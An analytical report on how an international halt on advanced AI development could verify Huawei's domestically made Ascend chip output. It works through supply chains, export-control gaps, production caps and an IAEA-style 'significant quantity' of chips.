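# Verifying China's Domestic AI Chip Production Under an International Halt

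## How Chinese AI chips are made and why US export controls do not count them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. China also makes its own, and the best known are the Ascend chips from Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and computers. Outsiders have only estimates of how many Ascend chips exist. This uncertainty is an inconvenience for trade officials, but it would be a far more serious problem under a halt regime, an international agreement that stops AI development beyond a set limit and has bodies and procedures to check compliance. Each party would want to know how many AI chips the others hold, how many they are adding and where the new ones go.

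*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to delay superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues drafted the agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. During the delay, the coalition would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation and restrict research that would make this limit easy to get around.

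The MIRI team would prefer to limit AI systems by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before developers train a system, so the team uses computation as a proxy. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which, unlike ideas, inspectors can find and count. The coalition would therefore locate existing chips, follow new ones from the plant to a declared data centre, and monitor their use there. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's total.

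Scher and colleagues argue that AI chip production can be monitored because few companies take part in it, but Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, bypasses nearly all the companies they list. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the specialised memory. Scher and colleagues concede in part of one sentence that "China has an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips", but conclude that monitoring still seems quite feasible. The web version of the same notes, on the site of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, omits the concession.

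### From a Huawei design to a server

HiSilicon, which the research firm SemiAnalysis identifies as Huawei's chip design arm, designs the 950. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) explains that chip designers work from a kit of rules that the manufacturing plant supplies for one of its processes, and that they produce files describing the chip's physical layout. In the keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), the Huawei executive Eric Xu described a single processor design that Huawei would sell with two kinds of memory. The 950PR suits the stage at which a model processes its input, and the 950DT suits training and the stage at which a model generates its answer. Xu did not name a manufacturer for any part of either chip.

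The layout files go to a fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers, which are thin discs usually 300 millimetres across. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and deposits more material. After hundreds of such steps, the wafer holds many copies of the same circuit. It is then sawn into separate copies, called dies.

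According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, does this work on a process called N+3. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for this process, so it makes fine features by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment, which slows production and adds chances for error. By Epoch AI's figures, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

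Yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects land evenly across the wafer, the chance that a die has none is roughly *e*^(−*DA*), where *A* is the area of the die and *D* the density of fatal defects. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's phone processors work, at 137 square millimetres each. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The 70% is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement of SMIC's lines. The formula may explain why Huawei switched to smaller dies. Its previous chip, the Ascend 910C, carried two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 carries two of about 400. On the same assumption, the yield would rise from about 18% to about 35%.

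Most advanced AI chips pair the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor and feeds it data much faster than memory elsewhere on a circuit board could. Two Chinese companies might supply HBM: CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC. Another firm may do the stacking. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack the wafers that CXMT produces, a step that Western memory makers do in house.

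It is less clear which plant supplies the 950's memory. Xu described both kinds as Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR because, in a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies, which suggests a slower and cheaper type that CXMT already makes in volume. For the 950DT, Epoch AI's median estimate is that CXMT and XMC supply most of the memory in 2026 and smugglers supply the rest. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume and that Huawei is shipping its own from an unnamed source. The 950DT is already in use, with a first cluster starting operation in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate and Downing's report are compatible if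 Chinese output is real but small, or if smugglers supply more of the memory than Epoch AI assumes. Old Korean stock is a poor explanation, since most of those stacks do not fit the 950DT.

Packaging places the processor dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, and encloses them in a protective casing. China is strong in packaging, and Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian among the firms with decades of experience. Huawei has not disclosed who packages the 950 or which foundry makes its dies, as Tom's Hardware noted when the company announced the chip. Outside analysts infer that SMIC makes the dies, and the inference is well supported. Technicians test the bare dies so that only good ones are packaged, then run the finished package at extreme temperatures and voltages. Huawei sells the chips that pass on computing cards or in large systems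 called SuperPoDs, the biggest of which, in the 950 generation, links 8,192 chips across 160 cabinets.

Anyone counting chips along this production route has to specify the unit, because the industry uses "chip" for both a die and a finished package. A million Ascend 950s contain two million processor dies. Production time also affects the count. Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished Ascend, so at any moment a good part of a year's output is unfinished in plants and warehouses.

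Packages also differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. An Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision and an H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so an Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100-equivalent. The MIRI team would let clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents go unmonitored, which by speed alone would allow 31 Ascend 950s. But the team would also cap the memory of an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes, and nine 950DTs in the 144-gigabyte version would exceed that.

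Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's. That would make Huawei a distant second commercially, but it is enough to fill 55,000 clusters of 16 H100-equivalents each, the largest size the MIRI draft would leave unregulated.

Huawei shares these plants with other chip designers. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC also makes AI chips for Cambricon, a Beijing designer popular with ByteDance, and phone processors for Huawei on 7-nanometre-class lines, so counting SMIC's advanced wafers would not give the number of AI chips. Epoch AI lists Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba as Huawei's rivals for CXMT's memory, so all five designers probably share CXMT as a supplier. Epoch AI does not name the fabs that make the rivals' processors. Biren's BR100, announced in 2022, depended on a foreign foundry until American rules blocked its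 access. Huawei may be leaving the lines it shares with other designers. Patel and colleagues believe that it owns and operates several new fabs, and cite reporting that these could together out-produce SMIC during 2026.

The Chinese supply chain is also narrow, at least for now, with one foundry for high-volume advanced processors, one large memory maker and a handful of packaging firms. The argument from concentration that Scher and colleagues make about Nvidia, TSMC and ASML might therefore apply to it, but Washington does not have the same access to the Chinese companies.

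### What Washington learns about an Nvidia chip

Companies in several countries record the production and sale of an Nvidia chip before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs the chip in California. TSMC fabricates and packages it in Taiwan, with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Nvidia then sells the accelerator to an end user, a distributor or a server manufacturer, which builds it into a server and sells the server. All of these companies have reasons to cooperate with the US government.

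In October 2022 the United States banned the export to China of AI chips above a certain performance threshold, and it has revised the rules repeatedly since. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers them. A company that wants to ship a controlled product must apply for a licence, and officials learn from the application what the product is, how many units will be shipped and who the stated recipient is. Scher and colleagues also list distributors' sales records and other financial information as ways to trace chips after delivery. Export-control visibility is the knowledge that the US government gains from licences, sales records and supplier reports.

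The export controls have failed badly at least once. In 2024, Huawei breached them by buying roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. The paperwork named the wrong customer. Still, a manufacturer outside China had made and shipped the wafers, so analysts could later estimate the quantity. Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million Ascend dies.

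US export records cannot be used to count Ascend 950s made with Chinese dies and Chinese memory. Huawei sends a design to SMIC, SMIC sends dies to a packaging firm, and a Chinese customer receives a server. No controlled product crosses a border, so nobody applies for a licence. SMIC, CXMT and Huawei surely know their own output to the unit, but they don't have to report it to the US government. Because export controls govern transactions and were never meant to count production inside China, even perfect enforcement would not produce a total.

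### The view through foreign inputs

The US government can still partly track Chinese AI chip production because the chips have relied on foreign parts and equipment. SemiAnalysis called the earlier Ascend a global chip, whose production relied on Korean memory, mostly Taiwanese wafers, and tens of billions of dollars of American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

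US analysts could use foreign suppliers' figures to estimate roughly the maximum number of 910Cs Huawei could produce, without China's help. Patel and colleagues put China's total purchases of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks. Each 910C uses eight, so that is enough for about 1.6 million chips. The 2.9 million TSMC dies, at two per chip, are enough for about 1.45 million. The memory figure is more useful because SMIC could make more dies, while China had hardly any HBM of its own to add. Neither figure is exact, because packaging failures reduce the actual number of chips and smuggling increases it.

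That method will soon stop working because Huawei's supply of foreign parts is running out. Patel and colleagues expected in September 2025 that Huawei would use up the TSMC dies within nine months, and in Epoch AI's model, the stockpile of foreign dies and memory runs out during 2026. New leaks through the export controls may replace some of that supply. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has warned that companies with approval to buy from TSMC could place orders on Huawei's behalf, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC was still making Huawei's network switches and server processors through shell companies in 2025. Such orders leave records, but under false names.

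The US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) show how a restriction can reduce what the government knows as well as what suppliers earn. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced limits on HBM sales to China, with full compliance due by the end of the month. Samsung shipped seven million stacks before that deadline, in open sales that analysts could count. Since then Chinese chipmakers have turned increasingly to the grey market, where TrendForce reports prices several times higher than buyers elsewhere pay. Epoch AI now estimates the flow from the monthly revenue filings of two Samsung distributors that allegedly take part in the smuggling. It treats revenue above the usual level as illicit HBM sales and converts it to volume at $15 a gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

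Equipment sales give a longer-lasting but less precise view of production. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing two years before, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some manufacturers publish their sales by country. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond dies together, reported that China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. EV Group, whose machines bond whole wafers, is private and does not publish such figures. A sale is also weak evidence of what the buyer will make. ASML may still supply certain SMIC sites with the NXT:1980, a scanner capable of 7-nanometre work, and some tools reach China through a third country without matching controls.

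Servicing adds a little to this picture. A complex machine needs spare parts and maintenance for as long as it runs, so a foreign manufacturer that provides them has a fair idea of where the machine is and whether it is busy, though not of how many of the wafers passing through it are Ascends. Export controls also reduce this visibility, because an American firm barred from supplying a fab soon stops hearing about it. Patel and colleagues welcome US plans to restrict the subsystems inside chipmaking tools, but observe that suppliers such as Switzerland's VAT Group would remain free to ship. That loophole would make Chinese production harder to slow but might make it easier to count, because those suppliers would stay in contact with their Chinese customers.

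Chinese firms are replacing the foreign machines. Huawei created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy them. Naura unveiled a machine for bonding dies in March 2026, and Hwatsing has become the national champion in wafer polishing. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* describes Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason developing tools specifically to assemble HBM, which could let Chinese firms supply the tools for that whole process within several years. Advanced lithography will probably come last. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines of that class until after 2030, so SMIC is likely to make its most advanced wafers with foreign scanners for the rest of the decade. The seller will know how many scanners it delivered, and perhaps where, but only the fab will know how many hours each one spends on Ascend dies and how many of those dies work.

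## Choosing the production rule and the margin of error

A halt regime could let plants such as SMIC's keep making AI chips but track each one, cap the number they make in a year, or stop AI chip production altogether. The choice of rule determines what inspectors must count. It also affects how much a counting error matters, because a 1% error amounts to twice as many chips if a plant doubles its output.

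Under Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, chip production may continue where the coalition can monitor it but must halt at any plant where monitoring is not feasible. Their notes also consider banning all new AI chips.

### Tracking every chip

Tracking is the most demanding option for inspectors. They need a count of the chips leaving each plant, then a record of every sale, shipment and installation for as long as each chip works. A correct count at the packaging plant is little help if the chips later disappear from a warehouse.

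The AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, recommends a similar rule in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, lists its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on Astral Codex Ten. Under these rules, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with their government and accept inspection, and customers would need permission to resell chips.

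The direct cost looks modest. A guess in Astral Codex Ten is that chip prices would rise by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year anyway. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the cost of the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Both estimates come from supporters, and the second covers data-centre equipment but not inspectors in fabs.

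A less visible drawback is that the world's stock of chips keeps growing. If the agreement collapsed after some years, the parties would resume the race with everything they had built in the meantime. Kokotajlo thinks they could then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would otherwise have had. Plan A would arrange for the new data centres to be destroyed if the deal fails. The MIRI halt might last for decades, so chips would have longer to accumulate.

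A weakness of the halting clause in Article VI is that inspectors must enter a plant to confirm that it has complied. If monitoring is not feasible for a practical reason, such as a packaging firm's poor records, they can still go in and check that the line has stopped. But if the Chinese government refuses them entry, other states would have to rely on national technical means, which are remote methods such as their own satellites and signals intelligence. SMIC makes phone processors on the same class of line as AI chips, so a plant that had obeyed the clause might look the same from orbit as one that had not. The clause is probably most useful as a penalty for firms that want to go on selling AI chips openly.

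### Capping or stopping production

A cap would limit how fast the stock grows while letting the industry keep operating. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rely mainly on heavy restrictions on chip supply, and thinks that in many cases these alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Plan A includes a looser version in its scenario for the 2030s, in which, according to Rodriguez and Cox, countries use tradable limits on computing power to hold economic growth to one doubling a year.

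Inspectors enforcing a cap would need the same plant counts as under tracking, and the parties would have to agree on a unit. Capping the number of chips would be a mistake, because Huawei plans to double the performance of each chip in both of its next two generations, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of a year's output could then quadruple by 2028 under a fixed cap. A cap in H100-equivalents avoids this but requires testing each new chip model. The American rules of January 2026 on selling certain chips to China offer a precedent. As Astral Codex Ten describes them, they require an outside laboratory to confirm that a chip is no faster than its maker reports. Capping high-bandwidth memory would be simpler because so few firms make it, but about half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 are 950PRs, which probably don't use it.

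The parties would also have to agree on how much production to allow. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, against 880,000 for Huawei. Equal percentage cuts would preserve this ratio of roughly 26 to 1, which Beijing would be unlikely to welcome. An equal absolute cap would let Huawei expand while Nvidia shrank.

A cap also gives plant managers a new reason to lie. If a fab has an unexpectedly good month, the dies it makes above the cap are a violation, and the easiest way to hide them is to record them as scrap. A fab capped below what its machines can make would also have spare capacity, which it could use within weeks if the agreement broke down.

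A complete stop is easier to judge. One AI chip with a manufacturing date after the cut-off proves a breach, regardless of the plant's yield or how many other chips exist. Inspectors would still need to enter the plants, because SMIC would keep making phone processors and CXMT would keep making ordinary memory. They could stay outside only if the advanced lines shut down entirely, which would also end Huawei's supply of phone processors from those lines.

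Stopping production would also slowly reduce public access to today's safe AI applications, which Scher and colleagues want to preserve, because nobody could replace chips that failed. Output also would not end exactly on the cut-off date. An Ascend takes about five months to make, so at the 2026 rate the plants could hold unfinished material for up to 370,000 H100-equivalents. A packaging firm could turn that material into working chips without any fab making another wafer. Each hidden chip would also become more valuable as other chips wore out.

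Tracking production while keeping the option to stop it therefore seems a sensible default. A ban is simpler in theory, but it reduces inspection less than one would expect, and its cost rises every year.

### How much missing output matters

No inspectorate will count every chip correctly, so the regime needs a margin of error. The acceptable margin depends on what someone could do with the chips inspectors miss.

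Scher and colleagues measure training in FLOP (floating-point operations), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. They would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. They set the limits low because, they say, nobody knows how much training is dangerous. Training some well-known models took only a few times the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24.

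An unmonitored cluster of the maximum size, 16 H100-equivalents, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at the draft's assumed speed of about 10^15 operations per second for each H100. It would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week. So even the smaller limit on training relies on people obeying the law as well as on the hardware limit.

If inspectors miss 1% of Huawei's 2026 output, they miss 8,800 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's median estimate, which is based on memory supplies. That is about 17,400 Ascend 950s, slightly more than two of Huawei's largest SuperPoDs contain. Together, these chips would perform 8.8 × 10^18 operations a second. The time to complete a training run is the size of the run divided by that speed, and the same formula gives the number of chips needed to finish within a year.

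| Size of training run | Time on 8,800 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents needed to finish in one year | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 days | 32 | 0.0036% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 days | 320 | 0.036% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 130 days | 3,200 | 0.36% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.6 years | 32,000 | 3.6% |

The largest training runs with public estimates used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the missing chips 1.8 years.

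Different assumptions could make these times longer or shorter. The speed of 10^15 is about half of what an H100 can do at 8-bit precision, so it already allows for idle time if the training uses that precision. At 16-bit precision, with the same idle time, every duration would double. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI thinks that Ascends probably fall short of their rated performance in use. But a secret project could shorten the time by training an existing model further instead of starting from nothing.

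The missing chips would also have to work together. Their owners could split them into 550 clusters of 16 to stay under the size limit at each site, but training across hundreds of sites is slow. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralised run reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. This offers some reassurance about the larger runs in the table but very little about the smallest. If a frontier model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 0.1% of that is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the level the MIRI team would prohibit.

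Repeated losses are worse than a single one. If 8,800 H100-equivalents disappeared every year at a steady rate, starting from a stock of zero, the accumulated chips would complete 10^27 FLOP in about 2.7 years, compared with 3.6 years for a single loss of 8,800. This assumes constant output, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's shipments will nearly double in 2026, from 800,000 units to 1.5 million.

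The 10^24 limit cannot serve as the standard for counting chips at a plant. Thirty-two H100-equivalents, or about 63 Ascend 950s, would reach it in a year, and two lawful clusters contain that many. No count at a plant will find a discrepancy of 63 chips in more than a million. Counting at the plants can only guard against larger projects, so the draft's other safeguards, such as whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and restrictions on research, must enforce the 10^24 limit.

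### What Plan A's 98.5% covers

The 98.5% tracking rate often cited in discussions of Plan A refers to existing chips, so it can't serve as a benchmark for new production at Chinese plants. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander attributes the figure to the project's supplement on covert projects, which estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The plan handles new chips in a separate step, in which auditors in the factories would make sure that the chips go to licensed data centres. Alexander gives no percentage for how many the auditors might miss. He calls control over the chip supply "easy", reasoning that few companies design or make AI chips.

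Plan A's main text uses another figure. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a column for a Japanese AI consultancy, compares Alexander's post with the plan and recommends citing them separately. In the plan, after a year of declarations and inspections, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. At first, investigators cannot trace about 1% of sales to a final location. They find half of that in data centres identified from satellite images, and the governments then offer cash and amnesty to whoever holds the rest. The figure of about 99% in Rodriguez and Cox is the share of AI computing power in data centres large enough to declare, not an estimate of how well a search would go.

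None of these percentages transfers easily to Huawei. Astral Codex Ten relies on customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to find chips outside the giant data centres, but only China could supply such records for an Ascend made entirely in China.

A small percentage can also be a large number of chips. Hamamoto reports that Plan A would account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 280 million. If the hidden 1% refers to this total, it is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what Huawei will make in 2026.

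Plan A can tolerate a large hidden stock because licensed developers keep improving their models under supervision. A secret project with a small share of the chips falls behind them, and Plan A calculates that it would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Under the MIRI draft, the leading models stop improving, so a secret project has a fixed target to catch up with and the same hidden stock is a greater threat. A halt regime therefore needs a limit in absolute numbers of chips, derived from the training run that is most important to prevent.

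### A significant quantity of chips

Nuclear inspectors already work with such a limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for material lost in the process. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

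The IAEA pairs the quantity with a timeliness goal, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month. They allow three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

An absolute goal is hard to meet at a big plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of which is plutonium, so the plant would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium annually. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA cannot close that gap by weighing more carefully, so it adds seals, cameras and more frequent checks, which a thief would have to get past as well as the accounting. A chip regime would face the same difficulty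 if Chinese output grew, since 1% of a much larger output could supply several secret projects.

The table above lists candidates for a significant quantity of chips. If the aim is to prevent a secret run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, the quantity is about 3,200 H100-equivalents, or 0.36% of Huawei's 2026 output. That seems a reasonable starting point. It is demanding, but a well-run count could perhaps meet it, and 10^26 FLOP is a fifth the size of the largest runs with public estimates. A goal based on 10^27 FLOP would allow 3.6% of output to go missing, enough to repeat one of those runs in about six months.

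Half as many chips can complete the same run in twice the time, provided that they have enough memory for the model, whereas extra time does not turn half a significant quantity of plutonium into a bomb. For chips, the size of the loss that inspectors must detect and the time allowed for detecting it therefore have to be chosen together. An inspectorate that checks its books once a year must be able to notice smaller losses than one that checks monthly. If 8,800 H100-equivalents went missing, they could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 130 days. If governments needed two months to agree on a response, inspectors would have to discover the loss within about 70 days.

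The IAEA's graded deadlines carry over well to chips. A finished Ascend could be in use within weeks of leaving the plant, so inspectors might check finished chips every month. Loose dies and memory stacks still need packaging, so a quarterly check might be enough. Inspectors could check wafers at the start of a five-month process even less often.

The parties will have to lower whatever number they choose as better algorithms reduce the computation required for a given level of ability. The MIRI draft would restrict research on such algorithms, but it is unlikely to stop all of it. If the computation required halved every year, a goal of 3,200 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 400 after three years, or about 0.05% of Huawei's 2026 output. Inspectors could hardly improve the accuracy of their counts that fast. The case for capping or stopping production would then become much stronger,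 because the same percentage error amounts to fewer chips when output is smaller.

Precise counts at the plants are worth less when the opening inventory is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. That range is about 150 times as wide as a 1% production error, which is 8,800 H100-equivalents. If the regime began with that much uncertainty about existing stock, even perfect counts at SMIC would not rule out a large secret project for years. Production would still need monitoring, because new losses would add to any chips already hidden.

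The percentages also depend on Huawei's actual output. If its 2026 output were twice Epoch AI's estimate, a loss of 3,200 H100-equivalents would be 0.18% of the total, and a verifier who trusted the estimate could overlook another 880,000 H100-equivalents.

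## Estimating Chinese output from outside the country

Nobody outside China has counted the Ascend chips leaving its packaging plants, so analysts estimate the number from the supplies needed to make them, mainly processor wafers and memory. They then compare the result with dismantled chips, company statements and sales figures. Their estimates of Huawei's 2026 output range from about 240,000 to 880,000 H100-equivalents. That gap is 200 times the suggested significant quantity of 3,200 H100-equivalents.

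Each Ascend needs two processor dies and a set of memory, and whichever is scarcer limits output, so an estimate has roughly this form:

*N* = *p* × min(*W* × *a* × *d* × *y* ÷ 2, *M* ÷ *m*)

Here *N* is the number of chips finished in a year, and *p* is the share that survive packaging. *W* is the number of advanced wafers, *a* is the share of those wafers that carry Ascend dies, *d* is the number of dies per wafer, and *y* is the yield. *M* is the supply of memory stacks, and *m* is the number of stacks each chip uses. Outsiders have some evidence about *W* and *M* but have to assume most of the other values.

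### Starting from wafers

Patel and colleagues projected that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer wafers would reach 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they called this estimate conservative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* implies a much lower starting point of about 20,000 a month, since it reports that SMIC wants a fivefold increase to 100,000 within two years. Neither figure includes the fabs that Huawei is building for itself.

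Allocation and yield matter even more than capacity. Suppose SMIC processes 50,000 advanced wafers a month, or 600,000 a year. Each wafer fits about 140 dies the size of the Ascend 950's, and each chip uses two. If a tenth of the wafers carry Ascends and 5% of the dies work, SMIC makes enough dies for 210,000 chips a year. If a third of the wafers carry Ascends and 35% of the dies work, it makes enough for 4.9 million. None of these values is absurd. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites estimates of Ascend yield between 5% and 20%, and the 35% follows from Epoch AI's illustrative phone-chip yield.

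SMIC can also quickly change how it divides its lines between Ascends and phone processors. Patel and colleagues explain that it gave Ascends a fairly small share in 2025 because small phone processors made better business sense. They think Huawei could cut back its phone chips without much harm to Chinese consumers, since Xiaomi and Oppo can still buy processors from TSMC. An outside analyst would have trouble seeing the switch, because the same wafers would enter the same building.

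Production time is another source of error. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, versus about three months for similar work at TSMC. Most of the Ascends finished in 2026 would come from wafers started before May, so the capacity SMIC reaches in December would hardly affect that year's output. At Epoch AI's 2026 rate, the longer cycle would also raise the amount of unfinished material in the plants when a halt begins from 370,000 H100-equivalents to nearly 590,000.

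In September 2025 Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for every processor die. They expected it to have only enough memory for about 300,000 chips. If they were right about the shortage, counting wafers would have overstated output about seventeenfold. This is the main reason analysts now prefer to start their estimates from the memory supply.

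### Epoch AI's count by memory supply

Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 production into four groups according to where the memory comes from, estimates each group and adds them up.

| Chip and memory source | Units | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 | Reported production target |
| 910C, foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 | Estimate of the remaining stockpile |
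| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | Forecasts of CXMT's wafer starts |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | Revenue of two distributors |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 | |

Half of the estimated units come from a Tom's Hardware report that Huawei was aiming for about 750,000 950PRs, with full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. The 950PR's memory is probably similar to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. Epoch AI adopts Huawei's target because CXMT made enough LPDDR to supply hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2026. That makes the target plausible, but Huawei could still miss it.

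Epoch AI estimates how many more 910Cs Huawei could make from its stockpile of foreign HBM. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of China's 13 million foreign stacks, or 10.4 million. It estimates that in late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but Huawei would have used 7.6 million to make them, because Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because smuggled memory in 2025 would have left enough of the stockpile unused to make them.

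The third group depends on how fast CXMT can start making HBM. Epoch AI takes its figures from SemiAnalysis, which expects the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the 30,000 rate only in December, and allows five months between a memory wafer and a finished chip. Without these two timing assumptions, Chinese memory would have supported nearly a million 950DTs instead of 240,000. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT.

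The smuggled group is the smallest and the least certain. Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that the two Samsung distributors had stopped supplying Huawei, because their revenue had returned to normal. Epoch AI still infers smuggling from the revenue of the same two companies, and assigns 80% of it to Huawei.

Epoch AI's total implies that each 910C counts as about 0.79 H100-equivalents, which is more than its successor. The 910Cs are 29% of the units but 39% of the computing capacity, and all of them use foreign memory.

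Epoch AI notes that its total is close to a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This agreement is weaker confirmation than a match between independent estimates would be, because half of Epoch AI's units come from Huawei's reported target for one model, the 950PR, and the Journal's figure is Huawei's reported expectation for all Ascend models. If Huawei was too optimistic about the 950PR, both totals would be too high.

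### How TSMC dies and foreign memory distorted earlier estimates

Huawei's Ascend shipments in 2024 and 2025 are very weak evidence of what Chinese fabs could produce, because dies from TSMC could account for all of them. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs, which have two dies each. Together these chips contain at most about 2.2 million dies. Even if a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed fewer than 2.8 million dies, and it had obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC through Sophgo.

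Patel and colleagues think that SMIC made some of the dies. An analyst who assumed it made all of them, and calculated its yield from that number, would have greatly overestimated how good its process was. If the analyst instead knew that SMIC's yield was poor but didn't know about the TSMC dies, they would have greatly underestimated Huawei's output.

Teardowns, in which engineers open a chip and identify its parts, revealed the source. As of October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory, according to IFP. IFP added that forecasts of Chinese production were based on models of capacity, and that China might not yet have made Huawei's AI chips in volume. A handful of teardowns can't rule out SMIC dies elsewhere in a production run of 800,000, though. Engineers could learn more by opening an Ascend 950, because its smaller die is a new design that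 can't have come from the old stock. Unless another shell company has placed orders abroad, every 950 contains dies made in China.

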